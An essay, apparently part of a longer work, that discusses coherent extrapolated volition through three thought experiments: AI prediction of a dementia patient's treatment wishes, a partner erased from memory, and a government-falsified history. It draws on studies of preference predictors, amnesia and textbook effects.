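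*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) tries to answer a long list of objections from critics. Two critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, worry that the model might fall back on opinions common in its original training data. Margo's doctors would then mistake an average person's view for hers. The proposal's defenders regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning might solve. Other critics point out that people post a flattering version of themselves online. The defenders reply that people also try to make a good impression when they fill in forms about their future care.

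Bishop, another critic, objects that a model built on fixed data cannot allow for experiences that transform a person. Earp and colleagues answer that human surrogates also rely on fixed memories of past conversations. That reply is fair when comparing a model with a daughter, but the objection is still serious for dementia. Margo wrote nearly everything useful before she fell ill, when she did not know what dementia would be like. A model that imitates those writings may also reproduce any mistaken fears she had. It predicts her choice, but extrapolation is supposed to correct that choice for her ignorance. Doctors could describe the present Margo to the model and ask it Franklin-Hall's question, but her writings may contain little evidence of how she would respond to that description.

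Tests have so far covered only parts of the proposal. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built a predictor from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which they describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Supporters of the P4 find this encouraging, but Starke and colleagues did not train a language model on each person's own writing. As of April 2026, the P4's proposers had not completed a detailed prototype.

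Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer to simulating individuals. They interviewed about 1,000 people at length, gave a language model each person's transcript, and compared its answers to survey questions with the person's own. Earp and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 85% from interview-based simulation, but this doesn't mean that 85% of the answers matched. People do not answer every question the same way twice, so Park's team had participants repeat the survey two weeks later and divided the simulation's accuracy by each participant's own consistency. Suppose someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68% of them. The simulation scores 85%, although almost a third of its answers are wrong. The method also requires a long interview, which Margo can no longer give.

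Other work gives language models a written description of a patient's values and asks them to recommend treatment. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a project in which Nolan and colleagues simulated urgent decisions for 50 patients and supplied the patients' values in several formats, including free-text narratives. Working from such descriptions is easier than finding Margo's values in thirty years of emails about other things.

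### One missing page

Suppose Margo never signed anything, and her doctors use a predictor to estimate the probability that she would have refused the antibiotics. They will withhold treatment if that probability is above 50%. The figures here are invented, and the predictor treats the records as independent evidence.

In a survey, 40% of women like Margo said they would refuse, so the odds that she would refuse start at 2 to 3. Her letters are full of small pleasures. If a woman who would refuse is half as likely to write such letters as one who would accept, the odds fall to 1 to 3. In 2009, after visiting an uncle with dementia, she emailed a friend that she would never want to be kept alive like that. A woman who would refuse is six times as likely to write this as one who would accept, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. In 2013 she wrote in her diary that the residents of a care home had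 seemed happy and that she had been wrong to pity them. A woman who would refuse is one fifth as likely to write that entry as one who would accept, so the odds fall to 2 to 5.

| Records the predictor has | Probability that she would refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and letters | 25% | Treat |
| Survey, letters and email | 67% | Withhold |
| Survey, letters, email and diary page | 29% | Treat |
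| The same, but with the page redated to 2003 | About 67% | Withhold |

If Margo's son tears out the diary page because it also contains family gossip, the decision changes from treating her to letting her die. In the last row, only the date on the page changes. The page then looks like an early opinion that she had abandoned by 2009, so the predictor gives it almost no weight, even though what she wrote about care homes is unchanged.

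Doctors could require a 90% probability that a patient would have refused treatment before they withhold it, since they cannot reverse a death. They would then treat Margo in all four cases, so the missing page would make no difference. But the rule would also override the wishes of many patients who would have refused and left no clearer evidence than an email.

A language model would not show its steps like this, but it could cite the email as its reason. Earp and colleagues consider a similar example, in which a model cites an email that a man sent to a friend whose father could not communicate after a stroke. They say people should weigh such a reason against everything else they know about the patient. In Margo's case, that requires somebody who knew her well enough to notice that a page is missing.

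Developers can also test how far a prediction depends on a single passage. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a suitable design, although it tests patients' statements rather than old documents. Its 13 conditions present a medical case either with no stated preferences or with one added sentence, such as a patient saying that quality of life matters more than length. Four families of language models then recommend a treatment and score how aggressive it is. Developers could similarly run Margo's predictor with and without each important document. If one page reverses the answer, her family should check that page before anyone acts on the prediction. Developers cannot use this test to find pages that someone has already destroyed.

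Two other critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggest a better safeguard, which is to have the model draft a person's advance directive while the person is still competent to correct it. In 2014 Margo would have noticed if the draft ignored what she had written the year before.

### Changed evidence and changed wishes

When Margo's son tears out the page, he changes the evidence about her wishes but not the wishes themselves. Even a complete set of records may misstate her wishes, because she could have changed her mind in 2015 and told nobody. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

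One way to tell a change in Margo's wishes from a change in the evidence about them is to ask what she would have said on a given date. If she would have given the same answer in 2013 whether or not her son later damaged the diary, he changed only the evidence. Her wishes changed if she would have answered differently in 2015 than in 2013.

Her dementia fits neither description neatly. She may no longer understand the question about antibiotics, in which case she cannot give her old answer or a new one. Franklin-Hall would say her last considered answer still counts, while Dresser would say it has no bearing on her interests if she can no longer care about it. More evidence about 2013 cannot resolve this disagreement.

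A predictor could also confuse a change caused by the illness with a change of mind. Earp and colleagues count it as an advantage that a P4 could learn from a patient's most recent weeks or months, when a surrogate may not have seen the patient. That helps if the patient was well until a sudden accident. In Margo's case, it would mix messages she wrote after her reasoning began to fail with evidence of what she wanted before. Developers who want to predict what the earlier Margo wanted must choose a cutoff date and leave out later material, so they again have to choose a starting state. Alzheimer's comes on gradually, so there may be several years in which nobody can tell whether the earlier or the later Margo was writing.

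### Whether the diary is part of her mind

Early in her illness, Margo may have read her diary every morning to remind herself what she had decided. If someone had altered a page then, they would have changed both what she believed and the evidence other people had about her.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's and writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. The notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so they count it as part of his mind.

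Clark and Chalmers count only some notes as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without question. He also wrote the information down because he accepted it at the time, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a mind can depend on a tool without the tool becoming part of it.

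If Clark and Chalmers are right, Margo's diary belonged in S for as long as she relied on it like this. A readout of her brain would have missed part of her memory, so a dynamic that starts from that period should include the diary too. Their doubtful fourth condition, that she must have accepted the information herself, matters if someone forged an entry. Under that condition, the forged entry is only a lie she had not yet read. If the condition is dropped, the entry is already one of her beliefs, much like a planted false memory.

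A diary probably stores facts better than values. The address in Otto's notebook is enough to get him to the museum. But if Margo reads that she would rather die than live without dignity, and can no longer understand what she meant by dignity, the sentence does not restore the value to her. Franklin-Hall thinks that while a person can still recall an old value with help, other people can help her stay connected to it, and that this connection may be good for her. Margo's diary could provide some of that help during this stage.

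By the time she has pneumonia, Margo paints and no longer opens the diary, so it is not part of her present mind even on Clark and Chalmers's account. A dynamic that starts from Margo as she is now can ignore the diary or treat it as a record of someone else's opinions, but one that starts from Margo in 2013 has to include it and check whether anyone has torn out a page.

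## A relationship erased from one partner's memory

Margo lost her memories to an illness, but some people might pay to have theirs erased. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), Joel and Clementine each hire a company called Lacuna to erase the other from their memory after their relationship breaks down. Suppose that only Joel has the procedure. Afterward, he has no idea that Clementine exists. She still remembers him and has a box of his letters, and their friends remember them as a couple.

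Nobody can yet erase a relationship from a person's memory. *Should We Be Erasing Memories?* (Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu) discusses a claim that mice completely lost painful memories when scientists made them produce too much of a certain protein. *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler, 2022) describes other experiments in which researchers removed a learned fear from mice by destroying particular neurons, or reversibly switched off a fear memory in rats. Erler considers it speculative that people's memories of events could be selectively erased. Erasing all memory of a partner would be harder still, because it would mean removing a great many memories that are closely connected to others.

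### What Joel loses and what other people keep

Joel no longer remembers the night he and Clementine lay on a frozen river, or any other time they spent together. He has also forgotten what he knew about her, such as what she is afraid of. Their private jokes are gone too, since they only work if both people remember them. Some of his habits may survive, and he may go on buying the tea she liked without knowing why. Some affection may also survive, since feelings can outlast the memory of what caused them.

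Clementine has her own memory of the frozen river. She still has feelings about Joel, which may now include the hurt of finding out what he did. Their friends know how the couple treated each other and what each said in private. The letters record what Joel felt when he wrote them. Joel also promised to drive Clementine's father to his hospital appointments until the end of spring, and her father is counting on him.

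The promise is the easiest of these to restore because, as with Fred's debt to his aunt, somebody only has to tell Joel about it. If he cares about keeping his word, he will want to drive the old man, even though he doesn't remember promising and no longer loves the daughter. Forgetting the promise doesn't release him from it, because normally only the person who received a promise can do that.

Telling Joel that he loved Clementine may not make him love her again. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, imagines a campaigner who erases her memories of sexual abuse, a character inspired by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement. Other people could tell her what happened, but rarely in full how she experienced it. Without the sights and sounds of a real memory and the sense of having been there, she might be unable to believe that it had happened to *her*. Zawadzki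 thinks some of the emotion could survive, because the brain seems to store it separately, but that the campaigner might find it hard to connect with a story she had only heard.

Joel could be in the same position with his letters. He reads in his own handwriting that he has never been so happy, and he believes it, but he may feel only what he would feel for a character in a novel. An AI could add every detail Clementine remembers, but he would then know what it was like for her to be with him and still not know what it was like for him to be with her.

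### Close relationships in people with amnesia

Research on amnesic patients suggests how much close relationships depend on remembering shared events. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) examined three patients. K.C., who injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981, and D.A., who caught a brain infection in 1993, were both 60. H.C., a 23-year-old woman, has had a poor memory for events all her life, probably because her brain lacked oxygen when she was a week old. The study used a standard questionnaire about close relationships to compare the patients with 20 healthy older men and 18 healthy young women. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for the two men.

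| | K.C. | D.A. | Healthy older men, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | 5 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Share of these with close family | 80% | 83% | 49% |
| Close friends made since the amnesia began | 0 | 1 | 5.1 since 1981, 3.4 since 1993 |
| Social activities (1 = several times a week, 7 = never) | 7 | 7 | 3.4 |

Only the difference in social activities, such as visiting neighbours and volunteering, was statistically significant. The healthy men had from 2 to 22 close relationships, so 5 and 6 are within the normal range. *Examining the role of memory in social cognition*, an editorial about this and related research, reports that the patients had smaller social networks, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

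H.C. had 7 close relationships, compared with an average of 8.1 for the young women, and was engaged to be married. Another patient, known as Angie, remarried after her brain injury. *Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, offers a possible explanation. It says that people with profound amnesia can still learn which experiences feel good or bad, and that this ability is crucial to forming and keeping relationships.

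Davidson and colleagues conclude that people with amnesia lose some of their relationships but not all of them. The relationships that last are often with family, where kinship and customs such as marriage vows help keep people together. Joel and Clementine have no such ties unless they are married.

K.C. is the closest match for a Joel who has read all the letters. He cannot relive any event from his life, but he kept much of what he knew before the accident, including who his mother is. His relationships still scored 3 out of 4 for closeness, about the same as the healthy men's. This suggests that people can stay close without remembering particular events. But the score came from his mother, and the researchers did not ask the patients how they felt or check whether their friends felt the same way. K.C. also never stopped seeing his family, while Joel would be meeting a stranger.

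Unlike K.C., Joel can form new memories, so he could get to know Clementine again and perhaps fall in love with her. But that would not restore the love he had before.

### Whether Joel's choice should stand

Unlike K.C., Joel chose to lose his memories. If he chose well, his choice is a reason to leave Clementine out of his extrapolated volition. If he made a mistake, like Fred's request for box A, the dynamic should correct it.

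Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, would largely leave the decision to Joel. They think people may decide for themselves how to use memory-modifying technology, as long as they do not harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. In the Big Think interview *Erase Memories to Achieve Your Own “Eternal Sunshine”*, Liao says that someone who takes a drug to feel less guilty about committing a crime would harm others. He counts living in falsehood as a subtler harm to oneself.

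Joel's decision hurts Clementine, but so would an ordinary break-up, and few people think the hurt makes it wrong to leave someone. His promise to her father is a stronger objection, because it gives him a duty to remember the hospital appointments at least until the end of spring, though a note in his calendar would be enough.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory*, Grau asks whether there would still be reasons to reject memory removal if it were reliable, efficient, safe and effective. One reason he considers is that painful memories teach people lessons. Joel could write the lessons down before the procedure, but he might not take them seriously if he could not remember learning them.

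Another objection is that people should live truthfully even when this makes them less happy. Erler distinguishes two parts of a truthful life: having accurate beliefs about oneself and one's past, and giving others an accurate picture of who one is. Joel now fails at both. If he tells a new girlfriend that he has never lived with anyone, he believes what he is saying, but it is false.

Some critics reply that memory is too unreliable for this to matter. One estimate is that people remember only about 30% of even shocking events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, accurately. Erler thinks this is too pessimistic. In a study of people's memories of hearing about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the average accuracy was 2.95 out of 7, or about 42%, and a study of memories of 11 September found about 70% accuracy after three years. People also remember the gist of an event better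 than the details, so a low score does not mean that most memories are completely false. For example, Joel may have misremembered the month he met Clementine while correctly remembering that he had lived with her.

Erler has more sympathy for the reply that other things, such as relief from severe trauma, can matter more than truthfulness. He also thinks people are sometimes free to do less than the best. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Walter Glannon, a young scientist gives a disastrous talk. The memory would drive him to do better work, but erasing it would spare him a lot of anguish. Erler thinks the scientist is free to erase it, even if keeping it would be better. He suggests that people who erase an experience should often keep the basic facts and lose only the vivid memory.

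Even if Joel has the right to erase Clementine, he might not want to if he knew more. In the film he changes his mind during the procedure and tries to hide her among his other memories. If an AI could have predicted this on Monday, Joel's regret would have been the kind that Yudkowsky wants the dynamic to take into account. By Wednesday Joel does not know what he gave up, so there is no regret to predict.

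However, Yudkowsky also wants the dynamic to consider what kind of person someone wishes to be, and Joel may have wished to be someone who did not love Clementine. Zawadzki makes a similar point using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between people's desires and their desires about which desires to act on. An intrusive memory can stop someone from living as they want to, so removing it can give them more control over their life. If that was Joel's situation, giving him the letters would undo the improvement. But perhaps he only wanted the pain to stop and thought erasure was the only way. If the AI can tell that he would have recovered within six months anyway, he chose without knowing a fact that might have changed his mind.

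Joel may not be able to stay ignorant for long. In the film, Lacuna sends cards asking a patient's friends never to mention the relationship. Erler argues that no society is likely to enforce such a request, and that none should, because people would have to hide their photographs and watch what they said for the rest of their lives. He accepts that friends may sometimes have a moral duty not to remind someone of a painful event, but he rejects a general legal right not to be reminded. Patients who knew they had erased something would probably get curious and ask. Since Joel could easily hear about Clementine at a party, it is less reasonable to keep her out of the extrapolation.

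### Joel alone and Joel with Clementine

Suppose the dynamic extrapolates Joel by himself, starting from how he is on Wednesday. He learns that he loved Clementine, that they fought, and that he paid to forget her, and he has plenty of time to think about it. He will probably want to keep his promise to her father, and he may want to apologise to her, but he has little reason to want her back.

After the procedure, nothing in Joel's mind indicates that Clementine matters. If the dynamic does not give him information about her, his volition may not involve her at all. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem in extrapolating infants on their own.

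The clause "had grown up farther together" is meant to prevent this kind of isolation. Yudkowsky wants the model to include predictable influences between people, partly because some of those influences make people kinder. If the dynamic extrapolates Joel and Clementine together, she can tell him things he would never have thought to ask, and he can find out whether he likes her.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Each partner's wish to be together is rated from −10 to 10. Thinking alone, the informed Joel is at −2, because he sees no reason to resume a relationship he paid to forget. Clementine is at 6. If each moves a fifth of the way towards the other's view after every conversation, they eventually converge on 2, and Joel wants to try again.

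But Joel has to take Clementine's word for much of what happened, so she may influence him more than he influences her. If he moves 30% of the way toward her each time and she moves only 10% toward him, they end up at 4. If she feels guilty and gives way to him instead, so that these percentages are reversed, they end up at 0. Real couples may not converge at all, since more conversations might remind Clementine why they broke up.

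Zawadzki adopts Françoise Baylis's view that a person's identity is a balance between how they see themselves and how others see them, which favours extrapolating Joel together with the people who know him. But he also warns that those who remember have an advantage over the person who forgot, because someone with an incomplete picture of their own life is easier to influence. They may also want that person to return to their old role. Clementine could change what Joel wants without lying, by telling him about the frozen river and leaving out the fights.

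The dynamic could start from Joel as he was on Monday, so that he and Clementine would argue on more equal terms, but this would ignore the change he chose to make. It could also start from Wednesday and let him read the letters and talk to their friends before he meets her. That would respect more of his choice, since he would get the facts back without the old feelings.

It is also unclear why Clementine should be the person he grows up with. If he falls in love with her during a simulated year together, this shows that he could love her, but he might also fall in love with his neighbour after a year. Yudkowsky's emphasis on predictable influences suggests including people whom Joel is likely to meet. Clementine would then belong in the model if they live on the same street, but maybe not if he moves to Montana, so his extrapolated volition would depend on his address. Their shared past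 is a better reason to include her, but Joel asked to forget it.

Clementine has an extrapolated volition too, and it may conflict with Joel's. She may want only the Joel who remembers the frozen river. Giving her what she wants would mean restoring his memories against his wishes. CEV is supposed to act where people's wishes cohere, so it would probably not intervene on this question.

### What Clementine told only her friend

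Letting Joel hear from others would make him less dependent on Clementine, but much of what they know about her is private. Suppose the AI has learned three things that Joel never knew:

- Clementine told her friend Ruth, and nobody else, that she would take Joel back.
- Before she met Joel, she spent a month in a psychiatric hospital, and she wishes him never to know.
- She once took $8,000 from his savings, and he didn't notice.

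Yudkowsky's definition has no special rule for secrets. The dynamic could use everything the AI knows, use only what the owner of the information would release, or let the extrapolated people decide.

| What the AI knows | Use everything | Use what the owner would release | Let the extrapolated people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would take him back | Used | Used if she is willing to tell him | Probably used |
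| She was in hospital | Used | Left out | Probably left out |
| She took his money | Used | Left out | Probably used |

Using everything, including Clementine's secrets, follows the words "knew more" most closely and gives the most accurate answer about what an informed Joel would want. Defenders of this option could say that Clementine loses little, because the real Joel never hears her secrets. Yudkowsky does not want CEV to show people its reasoning at all, because he thinks people should work out their own philosophies and would be hurt by seeing it. Keeping the reasoning hidden would also help protect Clementine. He also suggests that very rough models of people, built from little information, might be enough to predict some of humanity's shared wishes. For those wishes, the dynamic could leave out confidences with little loss of accuracy.

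For a single couple, however, the AI's advice can reveal a secret even without an explanation. Suppose Joel thinks there is a 10% chance that Clementine has been in a psychiatric hospital, and the AI advises him to take things slowly with her. If the AI would give this advice 90% of the time when she had been there and 20% of the time when she had not, the advice should raise his estimate to 33%. More specific advice could reveal more.

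Clementine might also object to an AI using what she told Ruth even if Joel never found out. Yudkowsky would probably have agreed with her when he was younger. He was then a "protected memory" libertarian who ruled out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent. He later became unsure, because removing all such effects would also remove a great deal of human nature. A similar doubt applies to secrets, although he was not writing about them. For example, Ruth might invite both Joel and Clementine to dinner because of what Clementine told her, and few people would call that a violation.

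Using only what the owner would release keeps the hospital stay private, but it lets Clementine hide the theft. She could also influence Joel by releasing only the happy memories. The rule would work better if the dynamic used what she would release after calming down and thinking about it, because the real Clementine may be too angry to admit that she wants him back.

It is often hard to say who owns a piece of information. Clementine confided in Ruth, so perhaps both must agree to release what she said. Joel wrote the letters, but Clementine keeps them. In the film, Lacuna's patients record what they think of the person they want to forget. Joel's tape would be about Clementine but in his own words, and he might not want her extrapolated self to hear it.

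Letting the extrapolated people decide fits Yudkowsky's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He applies it to a person's desires and personality, but the dynamic could apply it to information too. A calmer, better-informed Clementine might be willing to admit that she took the money, and Joel might agree that her time in hospital was none of his business.

Joel cannot say whether he wants to know a secret unless he knows something about it. The dynamic could ask him general questions that reveal nothing, such as whether he would want to know if someone close to him had stolen from him. It could then use his answers, and Clementine's, to decide what each of them learns next. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of repetition, in which each round builds on the last until the answers stop changing.

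The final answers may depend on the starting point. Suppose Clementine will admit to taking the money only if she expects Joel to forgive her, and Joel will forgive her only if she admits it herself. If she starts out trusting him, she confesses and he forgives her, but if she starts out afraid, she says nothing and he doesn't forgive her. Both results are stable, so the designers would have to choose the starting point.

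They would also need a rule for cases where the two still disagree. A reasonable one might let Joel's extrapolation use anything he knew before the procedure and anything about a wrong Clementine did him, but leave out her other confidences unless she would release them. He would then learn about the money but not the hospital, and she would decide whether he learned that she wants him back. But giving him back what he knew before the procedure goes against what he asked Lacuna to do, and he could say that the information was his and he had already decided to give it up.

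## A society whose textbooks and archives are rewritten

Joel's friends could tell him about Clementine because he was the only one who had forgotten her. A government that rewrites a country's textbooks and archives can mislead almost everyone at once, including the people who would normally correct each other.

Suppose that in 1955 the northern government of an island drove the southerners out of a fertile valley and gave their farms to northerners. It burned the land register and issued new textbooks, in which the southerners sold their land, wasted the money and came back to raid the valley. Nora learned this version at school in the north in the 1990s. The island will soon vote on whether to let southerners farm in the valley again, and she is against it.

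In the formula V = E(S, K, M), the false history has shaped Nora (S), most of the people who would argue with her (M) and many of the records the AI would consult (K).

### Whether a country can remember

Nora has no episodic memory of 1955. Michaelian and Sutton point out in *Collective Memory* that large groups usually remember events that most members took no part in, so their memory looks more like knowledge of facts. Small groups can be different, since friends who travelled together can also recall the trip together.

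People talk as if a nation itself remembered its wars, and philosophers disagree about whether to take this literally. Wilson (2005), in *Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis*, separates two claims that are often confused. One is that the group itself remembers, and the other is that individuals remember, but can remember some things only as members of a group. Maurice Halbwachs, who began the study of collective memory, wrote that a family could itself remember, but Wilson suspects he was more interested in how a family's traditions shape what its members remember.

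Wilson favours the second claim and combines it with Clark and Chalmers's idea that a mind can extend beyond the head. Visiting a relative's grave could then be part of remembering them. He admits that national commemoration is a hard case for him. Researchers who study public holidays and centenaries compare how different nations remember, and he leaves open whether their findings make sense if only individuals remember.

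Michaelian and Sutton are more willing to accept group memory in small groups whose members influence one another both when forming and when recalling memories. They leave the question open for large groups. They also discuss a model by Anastasio and colleagues in which journalists and intellectuals select what a society will remember, as the hippocampus does for a person. Textbooks and museums then help store the result. Michaelian and Sutton object that a society has several rival sets of opinion leaders, so nobody directs the whole process. A society whose government controls every school and newspaper would fit the model better.

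If countries do remember, burning the register gave the island a kind of amnesia. But Yudkowsky's dynamic starts from individual human minds, not a nation's mind. On Wilson's view, a yearly ceremony for the victims of the raid might be part of Nora's starting state. Her loyalty to the north is part of it whoever is right, so designers have to decide how to treat that loyalty without waiting for philosophers to settle the dispute.

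### How new textbooks changed students in China

Some of the best evidence on how textbooks affect people comes from a Chinese school reform. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines Politics textbooks, not history books, but the government openly wanted them to shape students' views, and the Education Ministry said that schooling should give students "a correct worldview". In the textbooks the researchers compared, the word for "election" rose from 2 appearances to 120, and "market economy" fell from 208 to 67.

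Provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who started high school one year apart in the same province could therefore have studied entirely different books. In 2013 the researchers surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, of whom 619 had used the old books and 1,335 the new ones. About 94% picked out the cover of the textbook they should have had.

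The researchers then estimated the effect of the new books with this model:

y = γ + δ + βN + ε

Here y is a student's answer, γ is the average difference for their year group, and δ is the average difference for their province. N is 1 if they used the new books and 0 if not, β is the effect of the books, and ε is everything else. Suppose trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.4 between two year groups in a province that changed its books, but only from 3.0 to 3.1 in a province that did not. The extra rise of 0.3 is the estimate of β.

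Most of the results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much students differ from one another. Positive numbers mean a change in the direction the government wanted.

| Attitude or behaviour | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that officials care about the public and bribery is rare | 0.16 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | Yes |
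| Doubts about leaving decisions to ordinary people | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Scepticism about free markets | 8.7 percentage points | Yes |
| Seeing ethnic minorities as fellow Chinese | 0.06 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Voting and other political activity | 0.08 | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | Yes |

Students also shifted slightly towards seeing themselves as Chinese rather than as "world citizens", but this change was not significant either. Their trust in banks, charities, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books seem to have raised trust in officials specifically.

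These effects are moderate for an average student, but they can change many people's views. Cantoni and colleagues calculate persuasion rates, the share of people who did not already hold a view and adopted it because of the textbooks. The median rate was 8%, and more than a quarter of the rates were over 20%. Earlier research on Fox News found rates of about 3–8%.

Some students may have repeated what they had learned for exams. The researchers tried to avoid this by asking for personal opinions in questions unlike exam questions, and students used the whole range of answers. A bigger limitation is that only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates took part. The researchers later persuaded 347 students who had ignored the first survey to answer a paper version, and 8 of the 12 main results were in the same direction as before. Peking University students are also unusual. They probably learned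 their textbooks better than most people, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which might make them harder to persuade.

The oldest students had left school nearly four years earlier, so at least some of the effects may last. But the study cannot show how many of these effects would disappear if someone corrected the books. Students who used the new books also knew more about China's local elections, so true information may have caused part of the change.

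### Two history reforms in Taiwan

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Taiwan's schools taught mainly Chinese history and little about Taiwan's own past, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. In 1997 they began to teach Taiwanese history as distinct from China's. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, compared people who entered junior high school just before and just after the change. Those who used the new textbooks were more likely to call themselves only Taiwanese, and less likely to call themselves both Taiwanese and Chinese. The effect was greater in neighbourhoods where fewer people identified as Taiwanese, perhaps because students there had not already picked up the message at home.

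A second reform, in 2006, expanded the Taiwanese content of high school history. Hong and Lyu (2024), in *Not Always a Panacea*, found that it strengthened students' Chinese identity as well as their Taiwanese identity. They think the new lessons made students curious about who they were and led them to look for more information about both identities. A government that edits a textbook may not get the loyalties it wants, especially if students can read other sources.

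### What the truth would restore

The AI can tell Nora that the southerners never sold the valley, and she may believe it. She will probably still trust northern officials, feel uneasy around southerners, and love the harvest festival that celebrates the purchase. She also has years of practice defending the north. Once she gives up the argument that a sale is final, she may say instead that families who have farmed land for seventy years have a right to it. That argument is respectable, and people who never heard the false history make it too, but Nora might not have looked for it if she had grown up with accurate books.

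These habits, loyalties and arguments belong to S, so correcting K does not remove them. Brandt's test would keep any that survived vivid exposure to the truth. How much the AI can correct depends on what evidence is left.

If a foreign library has a copy of the land register, the AI can show Nora who owned each farm in 1955. The Chinese study gives some reason to doubt that access to other sources is enough. Students who followed foreign media had different political views on average from those who didn't, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the textbooks affected the two groups. However, nobody had shown these students a correction of a particular claim, and a dated register is harder to dismiss than a foreign newspaper's opinion.

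In this version the AI could also try to measure how the false history changed people's views. If northern districts introduced the books in different years, it could use Cantoni and colleagues' method to estimate the effect and subtract it. But this would give the average effect in the north, not the effect on Nora. The comparison group also read government-approved textbooks, so the AI would be estimating the views Nora would have held if she had read the previous edition.

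Suppose the register is gone and only a few old people remember soldiers loading families onto lorries. They can tell Nora what happened and what it was like. But Michaelian and Sutton describe how people who talk about the past together can come to remember and forget the same details, and how one dominant narrator can shape everyone's account. Two witnesses who fled to different countries and never spoke again may therefore be better evidence than twenty who meet every year.

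The witnesses may also have little influence on the extrapolation. If there is one witness for every 5,000 northerners and the model gives everyone an equal say, Nora will hear the textbook version thousands of times for each witness's account. To prevent this, the dynamic would have to give more weight to people who know more about the subject. It would also have to run soon, because Yudkowsky starts the extrapolation from people now alive, and in ten years there may be no witnesses left.

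In the last version, none of the original records survive. Everyone, including the AI, believes the sale happened. Even the southerners' grandchildren learned about it from the same books and are ashamed of the raid. The extrapolation can look certain and still be wrong, as happened with Fred when the AI did not know that his bank records had burned.

The AI might still doubt the official history if the register is missing and every account uses the same phrases. It could then extrapolate Nora twice, once assuming that history is true and once assuming the north stole the valley, and act only on wishes that both versions share. Both might want to help poor southern families, but only the second might want to return their land.

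Moral growth could also bring the two versions closer together. Yudkowsky expects people to keep discovering that ordinary practices of their time are terrible, as many did with racial segregation on buses. A kinder Nora might want to share the valley even with people whose grandparents had sold it. But she will still not want to apologise for a theft she has never heard of.

### Agreement from a single source

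Suppose the AI finds that, after extrapolation, 95% of northerners and 70% of southerners would still want to keep the valley northern. Yudkowsky describes coherence in terms of how strongly people's volitions agree, not where the agreement came from, so by that description the island has a coherent wish.

Whether Nora's wish should count depends on why agreement matters. If agreement matters because everyone deserves a say, her wish counts as much as anyone else's. She did nothing wrong by believing her teachers, and it would be strange to punish her for their lies by taking away her vote.

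But agreement can also be evidence. If people with very different lives all want the same thing, the wish probably comes from something they share, such as human nature. That inference is much weaker if they all learned from one edited book, just as copies of a document are not separate evidence. The AI could give every northerner a say without treating their agreement as evidence of a deep human value.

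One way to test this is to compare people who used different textbooks. The persuasion rate that Cantoni and colleagues report for scepticism about free markets implies that about 64% of the students would have been sceptical without the new books, and about 72% with them. Most of the agreement therefore came from something other than the reform, possibly the old textbooks or something else the students shared. The comparison was possible only because provinces changed their books at different times. By 2010 every province except Shanghai had introduced the new books, so researchers had few students of the same age left to compare. An AI that studies a country fifty years after such a reform may find no one unaffected by it.

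### Ordinary upbringing and deliberate lies

One could argue that the false history should get no special treatment. Every school leaves out most of the past, and all children acquire loyalties before they can judge them. In Taiwan, one generation learned mostly about China and the next learned more about Taiwan. Neither had a neutral education that could serve as the true starting point. If the dynamic removed every attitude that came from selective teaching, there would be hardly anyone left to extrapolate.

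Letting designers decide which upbringings to discount is also risky, because they would be tempted to find indoctrination mainly in countries whose values they dislike. Shared loyalties can also be useful, whatever their source. Cantoni and colleagues note that beliefs instilled at school may reduce friction and help people cooperate, but that the benefits may go mostly to those in power.

The best argument for treating deliberate falsification differently is that it stops people from correcting themselves. If Nora's teachers had said too little about the southerners, she could have learned more from the archive, as Hong and Lyu think the Taiwanese students did when they looked for more information. The government prevented this by burning the register. If the resulting loyalty counted in full, any ruler who expected an AI to extrapolate everyone's wishes would also have a reason to rewrite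 the textbooks first.

On this argument, whether someone has destroyed or hidden the means of checking a story matters most. A legend that nobody invented on purpose can be just as false as Nora's textbook, but people can give it up when they find better evidence. A government can also teach true facts as propaganda, such as facts about elections that really take place. The AI then has no false belief to correct, and it seems reasonable to treat the result like other effects of schooling.

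Discounting does not have to mean deleting Nora's loyalties. The AI could tell her about both the expulsion and the fire, including the reason for the fire, then ask which of her attitudes she wants to count, as it could ask Fred about his dislike of Steve. She might keep the harvest festival and disown her distrust of southerners. As with Fred's pride in his grudge, her answer is less reliable if the same books taught her that good northerners never admit a mistake.

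### Values that belong to a culture

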